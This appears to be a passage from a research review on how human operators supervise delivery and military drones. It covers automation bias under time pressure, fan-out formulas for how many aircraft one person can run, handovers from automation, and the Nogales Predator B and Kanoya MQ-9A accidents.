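The results of the two experiments are compatible because a five-second limit leaves ample time for a task that takes two and a half seconds, while a limit near the average reaction time will cut many people off before they finish.

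### Leaning on the machine

Operators who are short of time can also cope by letting software do some of the planning. Mary Cummings studied this with Boussemart and colleagues in a simulation of missile planning. Sixteen people, mostly students, had five minutes to match missiles to missions. They could do it by hand or call up an automatic plan, which followed the fixed rules but was usually not the best one available. In the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

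Time pressure doubled the odds that participants would call on the automation more often (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither overall performance nor participants' sequences of actions changed significantly. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the automation may have made up for the lost time, or that the pressure was too mild to hurt performance. The reversed orders also gave participants a second planning problem, so some of the extra calls may have come from more work rather than less time.

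Individual reactions varied widely. Some participants refused the automatic plan because they expected to do better by hand. Several said afterwards that they should have used it once the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The best score under high pressure came from a participant who accepted the automatic plan as good enough and then changed the assignment of one pair of missiles.

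Using automation more is not necessarily a mistake. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on AI systems. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, such as a detour over a crowded playground. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, an operator might lower the parcel without looking for a child because the image-recognition software marked nothing in the customer's garden.

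Time pressure can make operators more likely both to accept bad advice and to miss what the software hasn't marked. Accepting advice takes one click, while checking it may take most of the time available. An operator with time to look at only a few things will probably look at what the software has marked. The two errors need different remedies. An "Are you sure?" prompt might help an operator catch a bad detour, but it won't reveal a child the software never detected.

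The system's design can also produce what looks like automation bias. In the 2017 experiment by Liu and colleagues, an image with wrong boxes went through if the student ran out of time. This would be recorded as accepted advice, even though the student might have been about to reject it.

### Advice before or after a first answer

The effect of advice depends partly on when it appears. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), online volunteers chose medicines for fictional sick aliens by applying a set of logical rules. They scored one point for the best medicine, half a point for a workable but inferior one, and nothing for a wrong one. The AI's recommendations averaged 0.70 points, and each came with a short reason.

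In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. One group had no advice, one saw it with the puzzle, one saw it only after giving a first answer, which they could then change, and one had a mixture. Half the participants in each group saw timers on the screen, including one with a recommended but unenforced limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. The table compares the averages for people without and with timers.

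| | Accuracy | Time per puzzle | Answers that matched flawed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 s | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 s | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 s | 36% → 44% |

The first row shows the speed-accuracy trade-off, with the time halved and accuracy down 15 points. People who saw the AI's advice with the puzzle were almost as accurate with time pressure as without it, and as fast as people working alone. But they also gave the AI's answer much more often when it was wrong or inferior. The gains and the extra errors roughly cancelled out because the AI was right often enough.

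Swaroop and colleagues call these matching answers "overreliance", but the measure would also count someone who reached the same inferior answer without being influenced by the AI. People working alone also made more mistakes under pressure. Coincidence is unlikely to explain all the matches, though, because under pressure the share of matching answers was 15 percentage points lower when people answered before seeing the advice.

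Advice may act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust. People who are short of time stop adjusting sooner, so their final answer stays closer to the anchor. If people answer before seeing the advice, their own answer could become the anchor. This would fit work by Cao and colleagues. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, that work found that people with less time to revise a first answer usually relied on the AI less. Time pressure may therefore favour whichever answer comes first, whether it is the person's or the AI's. The small rise in the last row of the table does not fully fit this explanation, but Swaroop and colleagues did not vary the time for the first answer and the time for revision separately.

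Their earlier experiment, with 159 people, gives weaker support for the main result. Each person alternated between five-minute periods with and without timers. When advice came with the puzzle, matching answers rose only from 51% to 56%, which was not statistically significant. People who had worked with timers kept working faster after the timers were gone. If drone operators do the same, a rushed period could affect how they check routes later in the shift, even when they have plenty of time.

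Asking for a first answer added 14 seconds per puzzle under time pressure, more than the ten seconds of slack in the 4-kilometre encounter. Puzzle times don't carry over directly to flying, but the method looks better suited to approving a route before take-off than to avoiding another aircraft.

### Deference or sound reliance

Suppose a delivery company finds that its operators accept 95% of the detours that the software recommends. The operators may have stopped deciding, or they may know that the software is good, and the acceptance rate alone doesn't show which. In the invented example below, each of two operators has judged 400 recommendations, 20 of them bad.

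| | Recommendations accepted | Good ones rejected | Bad ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 380 of 400 | 19 of 380 | 1 of 20 |
| Operator B | 380 of 400 | 2 of 380 | 18 of 20 |

Suppose two operators each reject one recommendation in twenty. Operator A rejects good and bad recommendations at the same rate, while Operator B catches nearly all the software's mistakes. To tell them apart, the company has to compare how often each accepts good and bad advice. Bad advice may be rare in normal work, so researchers have to plant it, preferably in a simulator.

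An operator who accepts every bad recommendation may still be relying on the software sensibly. In the alien experiment, people working alone under time pressure scored 0.51, while the AI scored 0.70. Anyone who could score no better than 0.51 alone would have done better by accepting all of the AI's recommendations. To judge whether reliance is sound, researchers therefore need scores on the same problems for the person alone, the software alone, and the two together.

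Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two halves by how often they matched flawed advice. Under pressure, both halves did better than people without advice, but only the half that matched flawed advice less often did measurably better than the AI alone. The way the halves were defined partly explains this difference, since accepting fewer wrong answers tends to raise a person's score. However, people's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which half they would be in during the last ten, so the difference was not just luck.

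The 2017 drone experiment offers a rougher test. Students reached about 85% accuracy with software that was right only 40% of the time, so they must have used their own judgement to correct many of its mistakes. With software that was right 80% of the time and the longer time limit, they scored 78%, about what the software might have achieved by itself, so it is hard to see what their judgement added. Both inferences assume that the software's and the students' percentages count success in the same way.

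Relying on the software for good reasons is still not the same as autonomy in the Swedish researchers' sense, the freedom to reason and choose. After weeks of experience, an operator may decide to accept all routine detours because the software handles them better. This is a real decision, made with time to think, though it covers routine detours as a group rather than individually. It remains a decision only if the operator would change the policy when the software got worse. Researchers could test this by making the software less reliable partway through a trial and counting how many bad detours the operator accepts before starting to check them.

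Researchers could also vary the time limit while keeping the advice the same. Suppose the AI recommends twenty bad detours, and an operator catches one when given five seconds to respond but eighteen when given thirty. The operator is able and willing to disagree, but five seconds is usually too short. If the operator still catches only one with thirty seconds, the extra time alone is not enough. The operator may lack the information to judge the routes, or may have stopped checking them.

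## One operator, many aircraft

An operator may be able to judge a detour in thirty seconds, but not if four other drones need attention at the same time. Delivery companies and armed forces both want one person to supervise many aircraft, and researchers disagree about how many one person can handle. Pilots struggled with three to five aircraft in some simulations but supervised an average of 76 in another without measurable strain.

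### The fan-out formula

The usual estimate of how many aircraft one operator can control starts from a formula for ground robots. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, derives the formula from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to bring it back to that level. Olsen and Goodrich use the term interaction "effort" instead, because most of the work is thinking, which is hard to time.

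Suppose a drone can fly for 120 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's time. Each drone then takes up 20 of every 140 seconds, or a seventh of the operator's time, so one operator can run seven of them. Olsen and Goodrich call the number of drones one operator can run the fan-out.

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

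With these figures, one operator can handle 120 / 20 + 1 = 7 drones. While one drone flies alone for 120 seconds, the operator has time for six others.

The formula gives an upper limit, because an operator with seven drones would be busy all the time. Several studies have found that performance drops significantly when operators are busy more than 70% of the time. Four drones would keep the operator busy 57% of the time and five would take 71%, so a cautious company would limit each operator to four.

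Designers can raise fan-out by making robots more independent or easier to instruct, but one can come at the expense of the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take more time than the robot saves. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, but usually doesn't get more work done. Interaction becomes harder as the number of robots grows, because the person has to remember what each one was doing.

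Neglect time also depends partly on the operator. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. The two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could run, and their error grew with the gap between the robot's ability and the operator's estimate of it. In the example, an operator who did not trust the drones and checked each one after 60 seconds could run only four. An operator who trusted them for 240 seconds would leave each one in trouble for two minutes.

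### Drones that have to wait

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another drone or has not noticed that it needs help.

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 20 seconds, the result falls from seven to 120 / 40 + 1 = 4.

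To measure waiting times, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people, most with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Three people used each of four displays. The simplest was a table of text, the second showed the table as a timeline, and the third added advice on avoiding busy periods. With the fourth, the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds, as on step 6 of the ten-step scale.

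Waiting reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others. Problems that nobody had noticed caused 63% of all delay when the mission needed little replanning and 72% when it needed a lot. People who received advice about busy periods became so absorbed in smoothing out the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble. Following the advice sometimes removed one conflict and created another.

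With only three people per display, these percentages are rough. The formula also treats all waiting as if it used up the operator's time. With four drones in the example, the operator would be helping one for only 80 of every 160 seconds. That makes sense if the operator spends the other 80 seconds unaware of a problem, but not if a drone is waiting because the operator is busy with another. Waiting times change with the number of drones, so those measured with four can't be used to predict what would happen with ten. Cummings and Mitchell offer their version as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact forecast.

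### When watching is most of the work

Both formulas assume that every drone regularly needs a person. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, by Adams, Sanchez and colleagues at Oregon State University (2024), instead considers delivery drones operated by the company Wing. These drones fly their routes and respond to many problems without help, so the pilot mainly watches. People can scan a crowded screen fairly efficiently, and each extra drone adds less work than the one before. The researchers therefore used a logarithm.

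workload = a(1 + r ln n)

Here, a is the workload of watching one drone, n is the number of drones, and r sets how quickly workload grows. The researchers chose r = 0.5, based on Adams's earlier work with robot swarms and for the FAA.

The workload is 2.70 times a with 30 drones and 3.25 times a with 90, so tripling the fleet adds only about 20%. If every drone added the same amount of work, the workload would triple. Adding a second drone increases the workload by 35%, while adding a thirty-first increases it by less than 1%.

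This equation describes how workload grows but, unlike the fan-out formula, can't be used to predict when the operator will run out of time. It also applies only to watching. Scanning a screen efficiently doesn't reduce the number of decisions an operator must make when each drone needs a separate one.

### Six pilots and 76 delivery drones

The Oregon State researchers then tested whether the number of drones affects pilots. Six Wing pilots each completed two one-hour trials, using the company's software to supervise a simulated delivery service around Dallas and Fort Worth. The researchers excluded a seventh pilot because of a mistake in the simulator settings. In the first trial, pilots supervised about 30 drones in the air at once. Three pilots had drones flying from 10 bases, which Wing calls nests, and the other three had drones flying from 24. In the second trial, all six had 24 nests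 and an average of 76 drones.

Each trial alternated between routine work and disturbances in ten-minute blocks. One crewed aircraft approached in the second block and two in the fourth. In the last block, the weather became too bad for flying. The pilots could not steer drones or assign deliveries, only pause the whole service. A pause stopped new drones from leaving, while those in the air finished their deliveries and went home. Of the disturbances, only the weather was supposed to require a pause.

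Sensors recorded the pilots' heartbeat, breathing, eye movements, voice and arm muscle activity. An algorithm used these recordings to estimate workload from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload and less than 20 as underload. The pilots also rated their own workload and answered questions about what was happening.

| | About 30 drones | About 76 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Workload predicted by the researchers' model | 78 | 92 |
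| Workload estimated from sensors | 28.5 (10 nests), 29.4 (24 nests) | 29.2 |
| Pilots' own ratings, converted to the same scale | 24.0 (10 nests), 20.8 (24 nests) | 18.4 |
| Average number of interactions with displays and manuals | 263 | 206 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 92.6% | 96.3% |

In routine work, having more drones made no significant difference to workload. A single approaching aircraft raised workload slightly, by about the same amount with either fleet size. When two aircraft approached, the larger fleet caused a statistically significant but very small increase. The two aircraft were also further apart on the map in that trial, which may have contributed to the increase.

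The eye-tracking data suggest why the number of drones had so little effect. With the larger fleet, 54% of the pilots' fixations were on the map of crewed aircraft and only 19% on the display of Wing's own drones. The pilots' main job was to watch for helicopters and light aeroplanes, and adding 46 drones did not increase the number of crewed aircraft.

Pilots responded less well when the weather changed. In the first trial, the simulated wind rose from 12 to 22 knots. When a question came up more than two minutes after the new weather report, four of the six pilots had not paused the service. Three still gave the wrong answer more than five minutes after the report. The weather appeared as a line of coded text instead of in the live tools that Wing's pilots normally use. The pilots did better in the second trial, probably because they had learned what to expect.

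### Does the experiment refute fan-out?

Adams and colleagues write that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse. The results do count against any theory in which every additional drone adds a fixed amount of work, regardless of how autonomous the drone is. They also count against the researchers' own model, which predicted overload even with the smaller fleet. The researchers attribute the wrong prediction to the modelling tool and the lack of good workload models for this kind of operation.

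But finding no significant difference among six people is weak evidence that no difference exists. To show that, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how large an increase in workload would matter, and then show that their data ruled it out. Their model predicted that workload would increase by 18% from the smaller to the larger fleet, which would be about five points on a measured workload of 29.

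Practice could have hidden a change of that size, because the larger fleet always came second. Among pilots who started with 24 nests, workload in the routine blocks fell from 34 to 25 within the first hour, and many pilots said they had been unsure what to expect at the start. An accidental comparison within the second trial avoids this problem. Pilots in the first week had about 90 drones and pilots in the second week had about 62, for reasons the researchers could not find. The two groups had similar workloads, but each had only three pilots.

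The high scores for situation awareness are also weak evidence, because a pilot could answer most of the questions correctly without following the situation closely. Two of the three questions asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status, or expected its operability to change, in the next few minutes. The right answer was nearly always "no". The third asked which aircraft was flying most erratically, and in routine blocks the researchers accepted any aircraft on the map. Only the change in the weather required action, and half the pilots missed it for minutes when they had the smaller fleet. The number of drones cannot explain that delay, but boredom might, since the pilots' own ratings were close to the lowest the scale allowed.

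The experiment also left out much of the pilots' usual work, including talking to staff at the nests. At a NASA-hosted meeting on how several operators might share many aircraft, Adams said that communication had affected workload and performance more than the number of aircraft had. The m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025) reports this as Adams's statement, not the group's conclusion. If Adams is right, the experiment left out one of the main things that would make a large fleet hard to supervise.

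The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. When drones rarely need individual help and the pilot's only action is to pause them all, a fleet of 76 may be little harder to supervise than a fleet of 30, because the pilot pauses either one with the same command.

### Pilots with three or five aircraft

Military pilots had much more to do in the NASA simulation, where they flew one, three or five large drones. They sent each drone to an area, set up its orbit, started a stopwatch, and moved the drone on after four or five minutes. They also had to avoid other aircraft and sometimes search for something with a camera.

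| | 1 drone | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts that ended in loss of well clear | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Extra time in orbit after the task was over | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Tasks completed in 40 minutes | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Tasks completed per drone | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Safety barely suffered, as only one of the three losses of well clear came from a late response. The other two happened when pilots turned back to their route too soon. But with five drones, each circled for an average of three and a half minutes after finishing. Pilots still got more done in total with five drones than with three, but less per drone.

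Monk and colleagues found that delays grew mainly where no alert prompted the pilot. Pilots heard a spoken alert for every conflict with another aircraft, but got none when an orbit was over or a drone could return to its route. They seem to have kept up with safety tasks by delaying mission tasks. That priority was reasonable, but it was partly set by the alerts rather than chosen by the pilots.

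Alerts worked less well when two drones ran into conflicts at once. The pilots took about 17 seconds to respond to a conflict involving the drone already selected on their display, and about 30 for the other. Some did not know about the second conflict until it became serious enough to set off another alert. In the 4-kilometre encounter, where an average response leaves about ten seconds of slack, a 30-second response would be too late. Pilots said three drones were about the most they could comfortably manage.

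### Searching for fires and finding drones on a map

Students had similar trouble in a simulated search for wildfires. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (Planke, Lim and colleagues, 2020), five aerospace students supervised three drones for ten minutes, then more in each of the next two ten-minute phases. They had to cover the search area while keeping track of each drone's fuel, navigation accuracy and radio link. Average workload ratings rose from 2.9 to 5.9 and then 7.8, while ratings of situation awareness fell from 9.6 to 6.2 and then 4.0.

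Participants could manage three drones but found more than six considerably harder. Planke and colleagues attributed this partly to interactions between drones. Three drones form three pairs that could get in each other's way or search the same ground, six form 15, and nine form 36. Participants could put drones into teams and direct each team as a unit, and those who did tended to keep a better overview. They still had to deal with individual drones when one had a technical problem or found a fire. Sometimes they failed to step in because they were busy, had overlooked the drone, or assumed the software would handle it.

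The number of drones changed, but the search area also grew with every phase, and the hardest phase always came last, when participants may have been tired. With five participants, the experiment cannot separate these effects.

The evidence for a limit as low as two is weaker still. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) put five military helicopter pilots in a simulator at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. The pilots used a touchscreen to give tasks to between two and seven drones. Occasionally they received an instruction to look at a particular drone on the map, and eye trackers measured how long they took to find it.

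The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four, 0.75 with six and 0.67 with seven. None of the differences was statistically significant, and pilots with four drones were nearly as fast as pilots with two, although Shillig and colleagues conclude that pilots lose track of drones when there are more than two. The eye movements are more informative than these times. When pilots were unsure, they often looked first at the wrong drone, especially one they had just used. An operator who makes the same mistake when giving an order could send the wrong drone to a new place.

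### One commander and a hundred robots

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested much larger groups outdoors. In its OFFSET programme, teams sent swarms of small ground and air robots into mock towns on army training sites to gather information and find targets. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

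In the team's system, the commander wore a virtual-reality headset and moved around a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander gave orders to groups, such as to survey a building. Software then chose suitable robots nearby, and the robots planned their own routes. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take its place automatically. Much of the mission followed a plan the team wrote and tested in simulation beforehand.

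At the final exercise in November 2021, the same kind of algorithm as in the Wing experiment estimated the workload of the team's two commanders. According to the paper's abstract, workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently", but the body of the paper reports that only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates (about 390) were in the overload range. Both statements can be true if the commanders had many short peaks. An average would hide these peaks, which may occur when a decision matters most.

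The trials show that one trained person can direct a hundred robots in a real place with unreliable radio links. They don't show that most people could, because both commanders belonged to the team that built the system. The missions could also continue when individual robots dropped out. If a simulated enemy disabled a drone, it flew back to the launch area and landed. A delivery company could not carry on in the same way if one of its drones came down in a street.

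### Combat drones and their pilots

The US Air Force plans to have fighter pilots direct armed drones while flying their own aircraft. It calls the drones Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), has ordered two designs into production, and wants at least 500 by 2032. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports a warning from Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, that the flow of information could overwhelm these pilots. It is still unclear how many drones each pilot will direct, but past suggestions have ranged from three to eight.

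Cropsey's warning, made at a conference on 1 December, is one official's judgement rather than an experimental result, but it is consistent with the studies in which people had to make separate decisions for each drone. A drone that finds a possible target may need the pilot to assess it, and the pilot can't make sound decisions about eight targets at once as a Wing pilot can pause 76 deliveries. The pilot also has an aircraft to fly, which leaves less time for the drones.

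Cropsey wants software to combine the sensor data so that the pilot faces a "largely intuitive decision". This would shorten interaction time and so raise fan-out. But software that makes a complicated situation look simple has to leave information out, and the pilot may not know what is missing. The pilot would still decide whether to attack, but the software would do much of the framing of the situation, and framing is the highest of the six levels of control.

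### How often each aircraft needs a person

Most of the disagreement disappears once the studies are compared by how often each aircraft needs individual attention. The table uses the original fan-out formula and assumes each intervention takes 20 seconds.

| Each drone needs attention once every | Fan-out | Time busy with 5 drones | Time busy with 76 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 seconds | 7 | 71% | Impossible |
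| 10 minutes | 30 | 17% | Impossible |
| 1 hour | 180 | 3% | 42% |
| 8 hours | 1,440 | Less than 1% | 5% |

The NASA pilots had to give every drone new instructions every few minutes, so they were near the top of the table. Wing's pilots gave no instructions to individual drones, which puts them below the bottom row. The swarm commanders are harder to place because an order to one group counts as a single interaction, however many robots carry it out. The number of drones a person can supervise depends on what the drones need from that person.

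The table has a serious weakness because it assumes that problems are spread evenly over time. Many drones can need help for the same reason at the same moment. Suppose a storm reaches the city and each drone needs a 20-second decision about where to land. With 30 drones, the last one waits almost ten minutes. With 76, it waits about 25 minutes, and its battery may not last that long. The operator's average workload would not predict this delay, because the operator may have had nothing to do all morning. A single command to send every drone home would solve the problem, but only if home is safe.

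NASA's Langley Research Center plans to have operators pass a drone in trouble to a colleague, who can then concentrate on it. This would work well for one faulty drone in a healthy fleet. It would help much less in a storm, when the colleague's drones would be in trouble too. (Passing control to another person also takes time.)

Someone also has to decide which events need a person's attention, and that decision largely determines how many drones one operator can supervise. Suppose every pharmacy delivery lasts ten minutes and the operator spends ten seconds checking each garden for children. Sixty drones would then take up all the operator's time, and 42 would take up 70% of it. An operator with 76 drones could not check every garden, even if nothing went wrong, so the company would have to leave at least some of the checks to the image-recognition software.

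## When the automation hands control back

Software that can run 76 drones without help most of the time will still sometimes encounter a situation it cannot handle. Many systems then pass control to the operator. Engineers call this a handover, a term also used for transfers of control between people. The operator has to take over just when something unusual is happening, often after a long time with little to do.

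### From limit to action

Suppose the delivery drone flies between tall buildings that reflect satellite navigation signals, and its position estimate starts to drift. A handover then takes four steps. The software detects that it has reached a limit, then alerts the operator. The operator works out what is happening to the drone and how the autopilot was responding, then acts.

The software may not detect that it has reached its limit. If the position error grows slowly, the autopilot will follow the false position smoothly, and the flight will look normal until the drone is close to a wall. Even if the software sends an alert, the operator may miss or misread it, especially if it sounds like every other alert or comes while another drone needs help.

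Nylin and colleagues point out that making sense of the situation can take longer than doing the whole task by hand. A drone that leans to the left may be compensating for a weak motor or correcting an error that exists only in its position estimate. The operator can't tell which without knowing what the autopilot was responding to.

Even an operator who understands the problem may take over with the controls in the wrong position. If the autopilot was tilting the drone into the wind and the stick is centred, the drone will level out and drift downwind as soon as the operator takes over.

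All these steps use up the same available time. NASA's pilots took an average of 8.6 seconds to respond to a traffic warning, and they did not have to work out what an autopilot had been doing.

### The ironies of automation

Much of the thinking about handovers goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aviation. Bainbridge argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them from the system, but still leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Operators then have an arbitrary collection of difficult jobs and little support for doing them.

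Automation also takes away the practice that those jobs require. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when taking over. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs more skill than normal.

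Operators who take over suddenly also lack context. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond at once decides with far less information.

Even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where little happens for only about half an hour, so watching closely all the time is not realistic. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and from more information, the operator cannot check each one as it happens and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

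As automation improves, operators get less practice at landing drones by hand. Suppose one delivery in 5,000 needs a manual landing and each operator supervises 100 deliveries a day. Each operator would land a drone by hand about once every 50 working days. If better software made manual landings ten times rarer, the gap would grow to 500 working days, or about two years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

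### The autonomy conundrum

Mica Endsley, who developed a widely used model of situation awareness, writes in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when they need to. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum, and others call it the autonomy conundrum.

Better automation can still make flying safer overall, even if operators become worse at taking over. In the example, suppose operators used to fail at 5% of manual landings and now, with less practice and awareness, fail at 10%. There are only a tenth as many manual landings, so the number of failures still falls by 80%. But a company that still assumed a 5% failure rate would overestimate how reliable its operators are as a backup.

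In *Automation, teamwork, and the feared loss of safety*, Svensson, Forsell and colleagues (2021) found that air traffic controllers expected more automation to improve safety as long as it worked as intended. The controllers also feared losing their skills and their awareness of the traffic if their job became monitoring the system and taking over when it failed.

The experimental evidence is mixed. The first volume of the US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* lists lower situation awareness among the main challenges found in about four decades of experience and research. But some early experiments that Bainbridge reviewed found benefits from automation. In one by Ephrath and Young, people performed better by hand when controlling a single thing, but better with an autopilot in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator.

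Johannsen and Rouse found that an autopilot's effect on pilots' planning depended on the problem. In abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, pilots with an autopilot reported planning in less depth, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions. When the aircraft itself had an emergency, they reported more planning, perhaps because they no longer had to steer. Automation can therefore free people to think, as the Swedish researchers argue, but they may not think about the part that the automation is handling, which is the part they would have to take over.

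People who took over from the faulty autopilot in the tracking test did better than the autopilot did alone, but their task was simple and a sound signaled when to start. The Wing pilots who missed the change in the weather are a better example of the conundrum, though the poor display may be part of the reason they missed it. Jamieson and Skraaning's correlations between automation and professionals' performance don't settle the matter, because they came from routine conditions, not failures.

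### Two consoles near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot switched control from one console to another. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, and its manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilots. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the flight from recordings and interviews.

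The control station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one while a Border Patrol agent used the other to control the camera. Each console had a lever whose function depended on which console was flying the drone. On the flying console, the forward position supplied fuel to the engine and the middle position cut the fuel off. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and operators usually left it in the middle.

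According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), a technician could not connect the pilot's console to the drone before the flight, so he swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles, which seemed to work. The drone took off almost two hours late, at 18:51 the evening before the crash. A log in the control station listed 16 console lockups since mid-December.

The accident pilot came back on duty at 03:00. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which did not have this lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. According to his training record, he had not completed the modules on handovers. Customs and Border Protection had allowed him to fly only with an instructor in the control station, but the instructor was in another building.

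Soon after the pilot took over, a screen on his console went blank and then came back with frozen data. He decided to move to the camera console. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers before the transfer, with a person at each console. But the Border Patrol agent left the control station, and the pilot did not use the checklist because he was in a "hurry". The autopilot was already holding the drone's altitude, speed and heading, so he probably had more time than he thought.

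Control moved to the second console at 03:32:57. That console's lever was in the middle position, which cut off the fuel, and four seconds later an engine-failure warning appeared. The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but did not know why.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains why the failure was hard to recognise. The engine data that would normally have turned red in front of the pilot did not appear on the camera console's upper screen. The warning was on a lower screen among others, with nothing to show which was most urgent. The alarm used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant the satellite link had failed.

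According to the technician, the pilot then said that the second console had locked up too. They switched off the ground transmitter so that the drone would start its lost-link procedure, which was to climb and fly a programmed route. The drone began the route, but without an engine it could only descend. It also shut down its satellite link and transponder to save battery power. All data stopped at 03:35:03, just over two minutes after the transfer.

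When the instructor arrived, he saw that the levers were in the wrong position, but the drone had already descended out of radio range. It crashed at about 03:50 within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

The second console had been working, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly. In 2004 a Coast Guard crew with a very similar drone had cut off the fuel in the same way and restarted the engine. The NTSB gave the probable cause at Nogales as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence. It listed the unresolved lockups, poor maintenance procedures and weak oversight as factors.

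The accident shows how an operator can have full authority over a flight and still not know what to do. The same person was in charge before and after this handover, so it is not an example of someone losing awareness through passive monitoring. The pilot's last major decision was to give control to an autopilot that could not restart the engine.

### A drone that was flying correctly

Seventeen years later, on 22 August 2023, the military version of the same drone, the MQ-9A Reaper, was involved in an accident at Kanoya Air Base in Japan. According to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the pilot had landed the Reaper by hand and had already set the throttle to idle when the radio link to the drone failed.

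| Seconds after the link failed | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The drone's software sets full power to take off again |
| 9 | The drone leaves the runway |
| 15 | The link returns, and the engine follows the pilot's throttle, which is still at idle |
| 19 | The drone stalls |
| 26 | The pilot sets full throttle and raises the nose steeply, which makes the stall worse |
| 30 | The drone hits the runway |

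The Air Force lost a drone worth $21.5 million, but nobody was hurt. The software had been flying correctly. The danger arose when the link returned and control went straight back to a pilot whose throttle was set for a different manoeuvre.

The crew had 15 seconds to prevent this. They could have moved the throttle to full power to match the software, or switched off the ground transmitter to keep the autopilot in charge. Recordings suggest they saw the drone taking off again but did not realise the lost-link software was flying it. The investigator blamed the loss of the link and the crew's failure to follow the procedure, and thought they should have been prepared. The pilot had more than 1,500 hours on the MQ-9 and the crew had seen link problems every day, so inexperience is not an obvious explanation.

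The design was also partly to blame, although the investigator did not list it as a cause. The software could give up control before anyone had accepted it. After Nogales, the NTSB learned of a proposed change that would block a transfer between consoles if their lever positions did not match. A similar check when the link returned could have kept the autopilot flying at Kanoya. However, a pilot who needed control urgently would first have to match the levers.

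### A question in place of a handover

Nylin and colleagues propose a way to avoid some sudden handovers. In their design, the Autonomy Degradation Workspace, the software stays in control when it nears a limit and sends the person a question early enough for a considered answer. The question concerns the goals or plans that the person is already working on, so the person does not have to start flying. (The design draws on the six levels of cognitive control.)

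One example has four steps and is set in a future air traffic system, where software resolves conflicts between aircraft while a controller sets goals and talks to other controllers.

Two airliners, SAS123 and KLM456, are at the same altitude and will pass within 5 nautical miles of each other, which is too close. The most efficient solution is to turn SAS123 slightly to the right, but this would take it within 2.5 nautical miles of the next controller's sector, closer than aircraft are normally allowed. A left turn would break no rule but would make the flight longer. A human controller might call the neighbouring controller and ask for an exception, which the software has neither the authority nor the means to do.

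To decide when to ask the controller a question, the software works out the latest time an answer would be useful and subtracts a fixed minimum thinking time. The controller can also limit how early questions may appear. Suppose the software needs an answer in five minutes, the minimum thinking time is two minutes, and the controller wants no questions more than four minutes before the deadline. The question can then appear between one and three minutes from now. Within that window, the software uses eye tracking and the controller's on-screen activity to find a moment when the controller is not too busy.

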